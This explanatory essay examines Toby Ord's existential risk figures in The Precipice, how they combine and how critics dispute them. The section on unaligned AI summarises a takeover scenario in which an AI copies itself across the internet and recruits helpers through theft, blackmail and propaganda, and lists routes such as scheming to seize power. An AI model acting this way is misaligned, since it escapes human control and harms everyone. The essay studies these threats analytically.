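# Toby Ord's existential risk estimates in The Precipice and how he reached them

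## What Ord estimated and what the figures mean

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates a risk of about 1 in 6 that a catastrophe will wipe out humanity or permanently cripple its future within the next hundred years. He puts the risk from unaligned artificial intelligence, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, at 1 in 10, higher than for any other danger in the book. Ord argues that humanity's power has grown much faster than its wisdom, that the first atomic bomb began a period of unusual danger, and that humanity cannot survive many centuries of it.

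### Existential catastrophe and subjective probability

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk of such a catastrophe. Extinction is the clearest case. The definition also includes an unrecoverable collapse, which would leave people alive but without civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, which *The Precipice* describes as a surviving civilisation "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Because the loss has to be permanent, a new dark age from which humanity eventually recovered would not count, even though it would be an enormous disaster.

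Ord counts a collapse of civilisation as "unrecoverable" if the survivors are more likely to drift into extinction than to rebuild, as he explained on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*). He doubts that this happens easily, because civilisation arose independently more than five times, and the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people without causing civilisation to collapse even there.

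Ord's figures are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly he believes something will happen, given what he knows. They cannot be frequencies like a car insurer's accident rates, because nobody has a record of many past civilisations from which to count how often they destroy themselves. Two informed people can give different estimates without either making a logical error, and new evidence can change an estimate a lot even if the danger itself has not changed.

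Ord distinguished his own estimates from scientific ones. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid more than ten kilometres across will hit the Earth in the next century. It is much harder to know whether humanity could deflect it, or survive the impact by living on stockpiled food, and Ord's estimate is a judgement that covers all three. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he did not expect his chapters to compel a reader to reach the same figures.

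### The table

Table 6.1 of the book breaks the total down by cause. Aird (2020) recorded every row in a public database of existential risk estimates. All the odds are approximate, and so are the percentages converted from them.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Chance in the next 100 years | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
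| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **Total natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** | **0.01%** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
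| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| **Total anthropogenic risk** | **1 in 6** | **17%** |
| **Total existential risk** | **1 in 6** | **17%** |

Anthropogenic risks come from human activity. Ord counts "naturally" arising pandemics among them because modern society has changed how diseases arise and spread. Air travel can carry an infection around the world in a day, though medicine has also improved greatly. "Other environmental damage" includes overpopulation, exhaustion of critical resources and loss of biodiversity.

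Two of the rows are residual categories. "Unforeseen" risks are those nobody has yet identified, including any from future technologies. "Other" risks are dangers that Ord identifies but does not estimate individually. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), Aird lists five of these: dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and the most radical scientific experiments. The size of both rows surprised Aird. The five "other" dangers share 2%, so at least one of them must be 0.4% or more, which is at least four times Ord's figure for nuclear war.

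### What the numbers count

Ord's figures estimate the chance of existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, but even careful readers sometimes confuse the two. Robert Wiblin opened the interview with Ord by describing the table as giving the chance that each danger causes human extinction. Later, Ord said of AI, which has the highest estimate of any single danger, "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk." He thought an AI that had gone badly wrong might well keep people alive, since humans could be the most interesting thing within its reach. His estimate for AI includes that outcome, because people kept alive by a machine would still have lost their future.

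One commenter on Aird's essay made the same mistake, objecting that the figures were too high because a pandemic could hardly kill everyone in remote villages, in submarines and on the International Space Station. Aird replied that if only those people were left, they might well never rebuild, or a minor disaster might kill them later. That seems right. A critic who shows that literal extinction is very unlikely still has to address the collapses and dystopias included in the same row.

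Ord's estimates cover the next hundred years, which Aird takes to end in 2120. Ord also writes "this century" in his opening chapter and uses the two phrases interchangeably in conversation, which matters a little when comparing his numbers with forecasts that stop at 2100. Aird's database spreads the total risk evenly, at about 0.19% a year. This helps with comparisons, but Ord did not think the risk was spread evenly. In 2020 he thought that AI or engineered pandemics well might cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, but not that they could really do so within one. A few safe years after publication are therefore weak evidence against his estimates.

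Ord also estimates the risk for the last century at around 1 in 100. When he gives this figure, he mentions only extinction and the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, not dystopias, so it is not quite comparable with his 1 in 6.

Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, when humanity loses its potential, which may come long before anyone dies. For an asteroid, that would be the last date on which a deflection programme or a food stockpile could still have worked. For climate change, it would be the date after which collapse was unavoidable. If warming passed that point in 2110 and civilisation collapsed in 2300, Ord's estimate for the hundred years from 2020 would include the catastrophe.

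Ord chose this rule to direct attention to the time when people can still act. It also makes the estimates harder to check, because someone alive in 2120 could see a thriving world and still not know whether the catastrophe had already happened. That person would also have trouble judging what Ord's number implied about policy, because the estimates already allow for the efforts he expects humanity to make against these dangers.

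### Adding up to 1 in 6

The eleven separate rows add up to 19.0%. That is about 1 in 5.3, which would round to 1 in 5, so simple addition does not quite reproduce Ord's total. Working with the chances of escape does. Assume that the dangers are independent, meaning that avoiding one of them makes no difference to the odds of avoiding another. The chance of getting through the century is then the product of the chances of getting past each danger:

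0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² ≈ 0.82

The 0.9 is the chance of escaping unaligned AI. The squared 29/30 covers engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks, and the 0.98 covers "other" anthropogenic risks. The 0.999³ covers nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and the last factor covers supervolcanoes and natural pandemics. Asteroids and exploding stars are too unlikely to noticeably change the result. If the chance of escaping all these risks is 0.82, the total risk is 0.18, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6. Adding the individual risks gives too high a total because it double-counts futures in which either of two dangers would have been enough to cause a catastrophe.

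Treating the risks as independent is a simplification. In a passage that Aird quotes, Ord guesses that about a tenth of the century's existential risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. This suggests that one war could raise several of the risks at once. If the dangers tend to occur together, the chance of at least one occurring is below 18%, though it can't be below the 10% estimate for AI alone. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the individual estimates, each of which Ord says could easily be off by a factor of 3.

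The risk is spread unevenly. AI supplies more than half of the total. *Critical Review of The Precipice* (Fodor, 2020) puts its share at roughly ten of the seventeen percentage points. Without the AI row, the same multiplication gives a total of 8.7%. Removing all the natural risks instead lowers the total by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, the dangers most people would probably name first, together account for about a quarter of a point.

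Nearly all of the 1 in 6 therefore comes from AI, engineered pandemics and the two residual categories, which have the least historical precedent. Arden Koehler, Wiblin's fellow interviewer, asked whether this was a coincidence. Ord thought there was a strong connection, because the more precedent a danger has, the more data there is to confirm that its rate is low. He added that a little new evidence could change the big, uncertain numbers the most.

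### What "unaligned AI" includes

The AI row accounts for much of the total, so its scope matters, but Ord does not define exactly which scenarios it covers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* distinguishes several ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A system might pursue its own goals and scheme to seize power. It might try to do what its operators want but make a catastrophic mistake. It might faithfully serve operators who are malicious or power-hungry. It might achieve what humanity thinks it values, but not what humanity would value after more reflection. Or an AI with no real goals might destabilize something else, such as nuclear deterrence.

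Most of Ord's discussion concerns a system that seizes control. In a passage from the book, published in Nautilus as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), he imagines an AI that hides copies of itself across the internet, takes over millions of computers, and uses stolen money, blackmail and propaganda to recruit human helpers. He also writes that any near-term attempt to give an AI human values would produce "only a flawed copy", so even well-meaning builders could end up with a shallow or disempowering utopia. Other builders, he adds, may care more about winning wars or maximising profits. This could mean that his "unaligned AI" category includes misuse, but that isn't clear, because such a system could still turn on everyone, including its makers.

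Later in the chapter, Ord explains that he concentrated on a seizure of control because he finds it "the most plausible existential risk from AI". He also mentions other threats. People might gradually hand over power to AI systems until the future serves inhuman values, or someone might deliberately misuse extremely powerful AI. Aird could not tell whether Ord meant to include these threats in the 1 in 10 or only to note that they exist.

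Ord partly clarified the 10% figure when he described it to Wiblin and colleagues as the chance that humanity "lost control of the future in a negative way" after creating something more intelligent than itself. That wording fits a slow handover to AI as well as an AI coup. It fits misuse poorly, because if a small group used obedient machines to rule the world, some humans would still be in control.

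If the row includes everything on Aird's list, then 1 in 10 is the whole danger from AI, and the chance of an AI seizing power must be lower. If seizure is the likeliest of the five routes and together they make up the whole row, it accounts for at least a fifth of the 1 in 10, so its chance is between 2% and 10%. If the row covers seizure alone, and Ord left the other routes out because he thought them negligible, 1 in 10 is both the chance of a takeover and roughly the whole danger. Aird was sceptical of that reading because Ord's table includes stellar explosions, at one in a billion. If the other routes are substantial but missing from the table, the danger from AI exceeds 1 in 10, and the overall total is too low as well.

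Ord's table is unlikely to omit a large threat that he discusses in the book, because it gives a total for all existential risk and includes residual rows for whatever the named rows miss. A plague that terrorists designed with AI could fall under engineered pandemics, and a permanent AI-backed tyranny under "other" risks, which include dystopias, though everything in that row totals only 2%. The most natural reading is that the AI row covers humanity losing control to AI, whether suddenly or gradually, and that misuse by people is counted partly or wholly in other rows.

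Differences in scope also affect comparisons between Ord and his critics. Fodor put the existential risk from unaligned AI at 0.05%, two hundred times lower than Ord's 10%, but Aird notes that Fodor's estimate covers a single pathway and leaves out misuse and competition between powerful AIs. Scope may therefore explain some of the gap, but it cannot explain most of it, because even if takeover made up only 2 of Ord's 10 percentage points, his figure would still be forty times Fodor's.

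## How the main figures were reached

### Natural risk

The estimates for natural risks have the best evidence, because humanity has faced these dangers for as long as it has existed. *Homo sapiens* has been around for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1% chance of wiping out the species each century, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.99^2000, or about 2 in a billion, so the true risk must be much lower than 1%. This argument covers every natural danger, including any that nobody has discovered yet.

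Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) formalised the argument in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They assume a constant extinction rate μ per year, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), and ask which rates would make 200,000 years of survival too unlikely. At 1 in 14,000 a year, surviving that long is about a million times less likely than if the risk were negligible, so they conclude with near certainty that the true rate is lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it is ten times less likely, so they conclude with modest confidence that the true rate is below this figure too. Applying the same tenfold threshold to the two million years of the genus *Homo* gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 a year.

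Per century, those limits are about 1 in 140, 1 in 870 and 1 in 8,700. Ord's total for natural risk, 1 in 10,000, is lower than all three, so the survival of our own species is not enough to establish it. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked about the figure, Ord also cited the longer survival of related species such as *Homo erectus*. Supervolcanoes account for nearly all of his total, and he explained that their figure is hard to lower until scientists understand them better.

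A long record of survival may mislead, because only survivors can look back. If people lived on thousands of planets and died out on most of them, the survivors would all see an unbroken record and might wrongly conclude that they were safe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that those survivors would usually see a short record. If extinction typically came within 1,000 years, a species that developed science in time would have had to do so unusually fast, and would look back on about 1,000 years of history, whereas humans look back on 200,000. In their simplest model, where the ability to do science arrives in one chance step, correcting for this bias never changes the limits by more than a factor of two.

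The answer fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop, because every observer would then see a record that long, whatever the risk. The three researchers find such a fixed timescale implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, which suggests the timing could have been quite different. Ord was a little more guarded with Wiblin and colleagues, admitting that some theories of how to reason about observers would, if true, cause problems for claims in his book.

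The bound only works for dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk. The same reasoning applied to the two centuries since the Industrial Revolution gives a limit of about 50% per century, which rules out very little. Industrial dangers may still be small, but there is no long track record to prove it. Modern conditions may also make old dangers worse. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) includes a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the bound leaves out how natural hazards might interact with the fragilities of modern civilisation.

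The bound also covers only extinction. For most of those 2,000 centuries there was no civilisation to collapse. Cities and writing go back only about 50 centuries, and Ord puts the equivalent limit for that period at 2% per century. His 1 in 10,000, which includes unrecoverable collapse, therefore requires some judgement as well as statistics.

### Asteroids and flawed calculations

Asteroids are the best understood natural danger, yet Ord's figure for them is still well above calculated estimates. In *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, a data scientist contrasts Ord's estimate of 1 in a million with 1 in 300 million, which the article attributes to the French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti.

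That comparison is shaky. In *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, Salotti (2022) studied bodies about 100 kilometres across, roughly ten times as wide as the one that killed the dinosaurs, and estimated the chance of such an impact at between 0.03 and 0.3 over the next billion years. Dividing the lower figure by ten million centuries gives about 1 in 300 million per century, but Salotti warns that the chance for the next hundred years is much smaller than that, because no known near-Earth asteroid is that big.

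Ord was concerned with smaller and much more common objects. He told Wiblin and colleagues that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across hits the Earth in about 1 in 1.5 million centuries. For the next century the chance is at most a hundredth of that, or 1 in 150 million, because astronomers think they have found all the nearby ones and none is on course to hit. But Ord's estimate of 1 in a million also covers comets. Comets of that size hit about as often as asteroids, and astronomers can't rule them out in the same way because they arrive from the far reaches of the solar system. They could account for much of the estimate, provided that a large impact would probably destroy humanity's potential.

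A calculation can also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a scientist who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the argument being sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Ord and colleagues illustrate this with an invented report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own estimate. Almost all of the risk therefore comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues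 cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals.

The correction makes almost no difference to a risk of 10%, but it can be much larger than a tiny risk. A second, independent argument reduces the problem. The survival record provides one because it doesn't depend on anyone's count of asteroids. The formula shows how someone could accept the astronomers' arithmetic and still reasonably hold a higher estimate, but Ord's own estimate remains a judgement.

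### Nuclear war

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war within a hundred years at about 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at 2%. Multiplying them gives 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. Before he did the research, he had expected a higher figure.

Ord's reasons for the low second factor mostly concern nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who helped develop the idea, thought it could cause extinction. The scientists now working on it don't suggest that it would, and Ord gave this weight because he would have expected them to be the most alarmed. He also found it hard to see why civilisation would collapse in New Zealand, which is an unlikely target and where people could fish for food.

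The rest of the 2% comes mainly from worry about the unknown. Nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years before anyone proposed nuclear winter, and a new arms race could produce far larger arsenals. Researchers also still disagree about nuclear winter. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe one study in which more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, and another that predicts much less soot. Ord's low figure depends heavily on the 2%. Someone who accepted it but thought a full-scale war was certain would still put the existential risk at only 1 in 50.

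### Pandemics

For natural pandemics, Ord starts from humanity's survival record and allows for modern changes that raise or lower the risk, such as air travel and antibiotics. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, objects that this is a reason to think the risk is low, but not a reason to put it as high as Ord's 1 in 10,000. He doubts anyone believes that 10,000 reruns of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. A commenter replied that it is better to imagine 10,000 different natural pandemics, some far deadlier than COVID-19, but didn't know how many would be catastrophic.

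Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, more than 300 times his estimate for natural ones, mainly because people can intend to cause harm. Evolution favours germs that spread, and killing the host usually hinders that, but someone designing a weapon can aim to kill. Ord thinks scientists who make viruses more dangerous in order to study them contribute little of the risk, since the results are not that different from wild strains. States have more resources and worse aims, and the Soviet Union reportedly made 20 tons of smallpox. But he guesses that small groups who want to kill everyone will pose more risk over the century than states. Such people are extremely rare, but the number of people with the necessary skills is growing fast. Ord noted that university students reproduced two major breakthroughs in genetic engineering, CRISPR and gene drives, within two years.

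Ord did not calculate the 1 in 30 figure from any of this. He gave factors to multiply for nuclear war, but none here. He also told Wiblin and colleagues that he had left out quite a lot about the worst possibilities, for fear of giving someone ideas. That is a sensible precaution, but it means readers can't check part of his case.

Thorstad found no argument in the chapter strong enough to support the number. Ord's list of laboratory escapes shows that labs are not safe enough for pathogens as bad as the 1918 flu, but the 1918 flu did not threaten humanity's future. A thousand-page report that the US government commissioned in 2014 on this kind of research modelled at most 80 million deaths. The Soviet programme was huge, yet one bioweapons expert concluded that it never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of even a battle. Ord's best example of people who wanted to destroy humanity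 is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Thorstad disputes that this was the cult's aim, and adds that a motive would not show that anyone will have the means.

Fodor's critical review on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, puts a number on each step towards extinction:

| Step | Fodor's probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| A pathogen capable of causing extinction is biologically possible | 1% |
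| Making it becomes feasible within the century | 10% |
| Someone makes and releases it | 20% |
| Public policy fails in all major countries | 10% |
| Medicine fails to respond in time | 10% |
| **All five** | **0.0002%, or 1 in 500,000** |

The result is more than ten thousand times lower than Ord's. Fodor based the 1% figure on how extreme such a pathogen would have to be. The deadliest disease that spreads easily between people, a strain of Ebola, kills about 90% of those infected, while extinction would require more than 99.9999% of humanity to die.

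Biologists have since identified a possible candidate. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that in 2024 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to research aimed at creating "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life. The scientists thought such bacteria would probably evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. If the probability of Fodor's first step rises to 50%, the chance of extinction becomes 1 in 10,000. That is still far below Ord's 1 in 30, which would require the five steps to average about 50% each. Part of the remaining gap may arise because Ord also counts collapses that leave some people alive.

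The best reply to both critics came from a commenter on Thorstad's essay, who pointed out that Ord's estimate covers the biology of 2085 as well as that of 2023, and that nobody can have data on 2085. The Soviet failures of the 1980s are a weak guide to the biology of 2085. But vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, and Fodor complains that Ord considers how wider access to biotechnology helps attackers but not how it helps defenders.

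Thorstad also says that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's figure, but expert opinion looks more mixed. In a forecasting tournament analysed in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), specialists put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 at 1%. That is about a third of Ord's 1 in 30, which covers more than extinction. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 0.01%. Ord's published reasons make a good case that engineered pandemics are much more dangerous than natural ones, but they don't show why the figure should be 1 in 30 and not, for example, 1 in 300.

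### Unaligned AI

Ord divided the AI estimate into two parts for Wiblin and colleagues. He saw about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a 20% chance that humanity would lose control of its future if they did. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 10.

Ord based the 50% on his own knowledge of the field and on surveys in which AI experts and the public gave roughly even odds. The surveys were weaker evidence than this suggests, because researchers' answers depended on how the question was asked. They gave AI an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. But when the question was about all occupations instead of all tasks, the date was 2138, which is outside Ord's hundred years. He reported the second result in an endnote. Experts' forecasts have since moved much earlier.

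Ord gave less support for the 20%. His main evidence was that the people trying to align AI with human values were finding it extremely difficult and were not very hopeful. Koehler objected that 20% seemed high for an outcome that nobody wants and that people would bring on themselves. Ord replied that countries had strategic reasons to build nuclear weapons despite the danger, and that AI could be similar. He also expected the arguments about AI to remain uncertain, so some developers would think the danger was small, and they would be the ones to go ahead.

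The final figure is very sensitive to this second factor. If it falls from 20% to 4%, the AI risk becomes 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, or 1 in 50. With every other row unchanged, Ord's total risk would drop from 1 in 6 to about 1 in 10. Ord did not think 2% was an unreasonable estimate for AI. He said it was "not all that different" from his own, because modest evidence could move someone from one to the other and the practical response would be much the same. Raising the first factor has less effect, since even certainty that such AI is coming would only double the AI row to 20%.

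Fodor also starts from 50%, so Fodor and Ord disagree only about what happens next. Fodor gives a 10% chance that the AI gains the power to dominate humanity, 10% that it has a reason to, and 10% that it then causes extinction or keeps control permanently. Multiplied together, these give 0.1%, compared with Ord's 20%. Fodor argues that intelligence alone doesn't bring power. Hitler and Stalin took over existing states through political skill, and an AI without a body would struggle to inspire the same loyalty or fear. Fodor also doubts that an AI would necessarily try to maximise a reward, and thinks that one in power might later change its values.

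A commenter replied that it doesn't matter whether "intelligence" is the right word, because future AI could surpass humans in whatever abilities do bring power. The commenter also thought it very unlikely that an AI misaligned enough to subjugate humanity would later relent, and gave the last step a probability of 99%. That change alone raises Fodor's result from 0.05% to about 0.5%. The commenter's own estimates were about 1% for a takeover by a single AI and 8% if many AI systems could coordinate. The 8% estimate is close to Ord's figure, so the choice of scenario can matter as much as the evidence for any one step.

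### Why 1 in 6 and not 1 in 3

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his best guess for the total risk would be about 1 in 3 if humanity carried on mostly ignoring these dangers. The published figure is lower, at 1 in 6, because he expects humanity to respond. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which humanity will probably remove. He expects that as AI and biotechnology mature, their power will become impossible to ignore and near misses will frighten people into acting.

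Ord's figures already assume that defences will improve somewhat, so a critic who says better vaccines will lower the risk has to argue that they will help more than he expects. Someone who accepts his 1 in 3 figure but doubts that governments will respond should put the risk above 1 in 6.

Ord suggested that 1 in 3 might be the better headline, since he thought a very determined effort could remove nearly all of the risk. He published the lower figure because "business as usual" is hard to define. It might mean that efforts to reduce the risks stay at their present level or that they keep growing as they have been, which are very different assumptions over a century. An ordinary probability avoids that choice because it is a best guess at what will happen, but it awkwardly required Ord to guess how many people would take his advice.

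## Why Ord published numbers and how far they can be trusted

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that it would be "almost irresponsible" to write a whole book calling dangers "serious" without giving figures, because readers would have to guess what he meant. The word could describe a one-in-a-million risk, which is enough for people to put on a seat belt for a short drive to the shops, or a one-in-ten risk, which is a hundred thousand times greater.

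Ord similarly notes in his first chapter that "grave risk" could mean anything from 1% to 99%. But *The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk* argues that any estimate of an unprecedented long-term danger is about that uncertain, so the vague phrase may be as accurate as anyone can honestly be. That might be fair if AI were the only danger in the book, but the same phrase would also describe the risk from supervolcanoes, which Ord thinks are a thousand times less likely than AI to destroy humanity's potential.

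Numbers also let people combine risks. Ord puts the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would escalate to nuclear war with the Soviet Union at 10 to 50%. President Kennedy put it at between one in three and even. Ord thinks that was somewhat too pessimistic given what Kennedy knew, but about right given what was revealed later, including that the Soviets had more than 90 tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba. He warns against treating the chance of nuclear war as the chance that humanity ends. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the chance of a nuclear war causing an existential catastrophe was 2%. If that also held in 1962, multiplying it by Ord's 10 to 50% gives the crisis an existential risk of between 0.2% and 1%.

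The book's main thesis, that humanity cannot survive many centuries of the present danger, also depends on numbers. At a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would last six centuries on average, compared with a hundred centuries at 1 in 100. Ord accepted in the interview that a 1% risk would still be a strong reason to act, but also that the dangerous period could then last a very long time.

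### What a factor of 3 allows

Ord keeps his own estimates separate from the scientific ones. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his advice not to treat his numbers as "completely objective" or precise, since he means them to show only the right order of magnitude, or power of ten. The New York Review of Books quotes his concession that AI is "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book".

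The factor of 3 that the table's caption allows for each estimate, in either direction, gives a wide range:

| | Three times lower | As published | Three times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1.1% | 3.3% | 10% |
| Total risk, if only the AI row is wrong | 12% | 1 in 6 | 36% |
| Total risk, if every row is wrong in the same direction | 6% | 1 in 6 | 47% |

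The last row is an extreme case but not absurd, because Ord made all the estimates himself. If he is too gloomy about how governments will handle AI, he is probably also too gloomy about how they will handle pandemics.

It isn't obvious what it means for a subjective probability to be wrong. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he imagines someone much better informed than anyone alive today, considers a broad range of figures that person might give for the AI risk, and takes the average. An average can be far from the most likely value. Suppose Ord saw a 90% chance that the informed person would say 2% and a 10% chance that they would say 82%. His estimate would be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82% = 10%, even though he would see a 90% chance that better information would lower it.

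Aird found a factor of 3 surprisingly precise for this subject, and thought it might be reasonable to remain unsure about the order of magnitude even after years of research. The true AI risk could also be a hundred times lower than Ord's 10%, but not a hundred times higher, since that would exceed 100%. A commenter suggested that the caption merely restates Ord's other warning, about orders of magnitude. On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between neighboring powers of ten is a factor of √10, or about 3.2, so an estimate off by more than that would round to a different power of ten. This may explain the choice of 3, but it doesn't show that the estimates are that accurate.

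Ord's own remarks suggest a wider range for AI risk than the 3.3% to 30% implied by the caption. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if people create something more intelligent than humanity, a reasonable starting estimate for the chance that humans stop being in charge is somewhere between 5% and 95%. Multiplying this by his 50% estimate for the chance that people create it gives 2.5% to 47.5%.

### Whether 1% would call for the same action as 10%

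Ord mainly answers worries about precision by arguing that the exact figure matters less than it seems. In the book he applies his argument about 2% even to someone who puts the AI risk at 1 in 100. He argues that modest evidence could close the gap between that figure and his own, and that either would make AI a global priority.

The point about evidence is arithmetically correct. Going from 1% to 10% changes the odds from 1:99 to 1:9, which takes evidence 11 times as likely to appear if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A good medical test can provide evidence that strong, but nobody has such a test for AI.

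Whether the exact risk matters to a decision depends on what the action costs. Suppose a hypothetical programme costs $10 billion and removes a hundredth of the AI risk, the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, and a government values each life at $1 million. The programme is then worth its cost if the risk is above 1 in 8,000, whether the true figure is 1%, 2% or 10%. Now suppose a worldwide ban would halve the risk but cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. The ban is worth its cost only if the risk is above 2.5%, so someone who believes Ord's 10% should support it and someone who believes 2% should oppose it. Counting future generations, as Ord does, would make both thresholds far lower. The New York Review of Books objects that this way of counting could oblige people alive today to make almost unlimited sacrifices.

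Ord's argument fails when people have to divide resources between dangers. He proposes that if nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, the world should ideally spend on each in proportion to its share of the total. With his other rows unchanged, that rule gives these results:

| AI risk | Share of spending for AI | Share for engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 18% |
| 2% | 18% | 30% |
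| 1% | 10% | 33% |

Ord's 10% estimate for AI risk is three times his estimate for engineered pandemics, but if he had put AI risk at 1%, it would be less than a third of the pandemic figure. Ord recognises the problem and writes, in a passage that *Critical Review of The Precipice* quotes, that the total risk is very sensitive to the top few estimates, which are among the least well understood.

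Four reviewers spent seven weeks on a critique of the book's sixth chapter, which contains the table. They noted that Ord also gives no proof of his rule and makes little attempt to estimate how easy each risk is to reduce. They suspected that some risks are much easier to reduce than others. Scientists understand pandemics fairly well, and much of the remaining work is engineering and regulation, whereas nobody can say precisely how an AI catastrophe would unfold.

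Ord also described to Wiblin and colleagues a simple model in which the value of halving this century's risk doesn't depend on how large the risk is. If the risk is the same in every century, humanity lasts on average for one century divided by that risk. At 10% per century, halving this century's risk removes 5 percentage points and protects an expected future of 10 centuries, which is worth 0.05 × 10 = half a century. At 1%, it removes half a point and protects 100 centuries, which is again worth half a century. Koehler found this suspicious. Ord agreed that the result changes if the present is unusually dangerous and later centuries will be safer, because reducing this century's risk is then more valuable the higher that risk is. The book argues that the present is such a time, so on its view the size of the estimate matters.

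### Whether any such probability is fit for policy

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on estimates like Ord's figure for AI. They think companies and researchers may find such forecasts useful, and do not object to them in principle. But in their view, a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify the restriction to those people, and it can't do that with a number that has no sound method behind it.

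Forecasters can sometimes estimate a risk by counting similar past events. Car insurers do this, and their estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which drivers they compare. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps much in judging whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters can also calculate a risk from a reliable theory. Asteroid researchers use both methods, extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to large ones and using physics to work out the damage. There is no comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop.

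That leaves personal judgement, which people usually trust when the forecaster has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor show why a record is little help with rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is equally good but never gives a figure below 1%. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule and about a trillion with another. Ord's 10% is larger, and it would be easier to detect that a forecaster never went below 10%. By their formula, that would still take on the order of ten thousand forecasts with the first rule, far more than anyone could check for events like the end of civilisation.

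People's estimates can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes surveys in which college graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When the researchers instead asked for odds of "1 in X", and first gave examples of unlikely events such as death by lightning, the median fell to 1 in 15 million. Ord thought about his figures for far longer than a survey respondent would, but the result is still a reason for caution about the public surveys he cited to support his 50% chance of superhuman AI.

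Ord's best answer is that governments can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. A government that turns down the $10 billion programme is acting as if the AI risk were below 1 in 8,000, even if its officials say they don't know the risk. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, who is sceptical of these estimates, describes a popular version of this argument, which says it's better to make up a number and base the decision on it than to make up the decision itself. Someone who has never looked up Tanzania's population still knows it is more than ten and less than a trillion. titotal replies that natural limits constrain guesses about a country's population, but a guess about a very unlikely event can be wrong by almost any factor.

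The argument shows that ignorance is not a neutral position, but it doesn't make Ord's figure more reliable. A decision implies only that the risk is above or below some threshold, so an official could approve the cheap programme without choosing between 1% and 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers replied that, because the risk is uncertain, the policies should also work well if it is high. That seems right, because a government that considers only policies worth adopting at negligible risk is in effect assuming that the risk is negligible.

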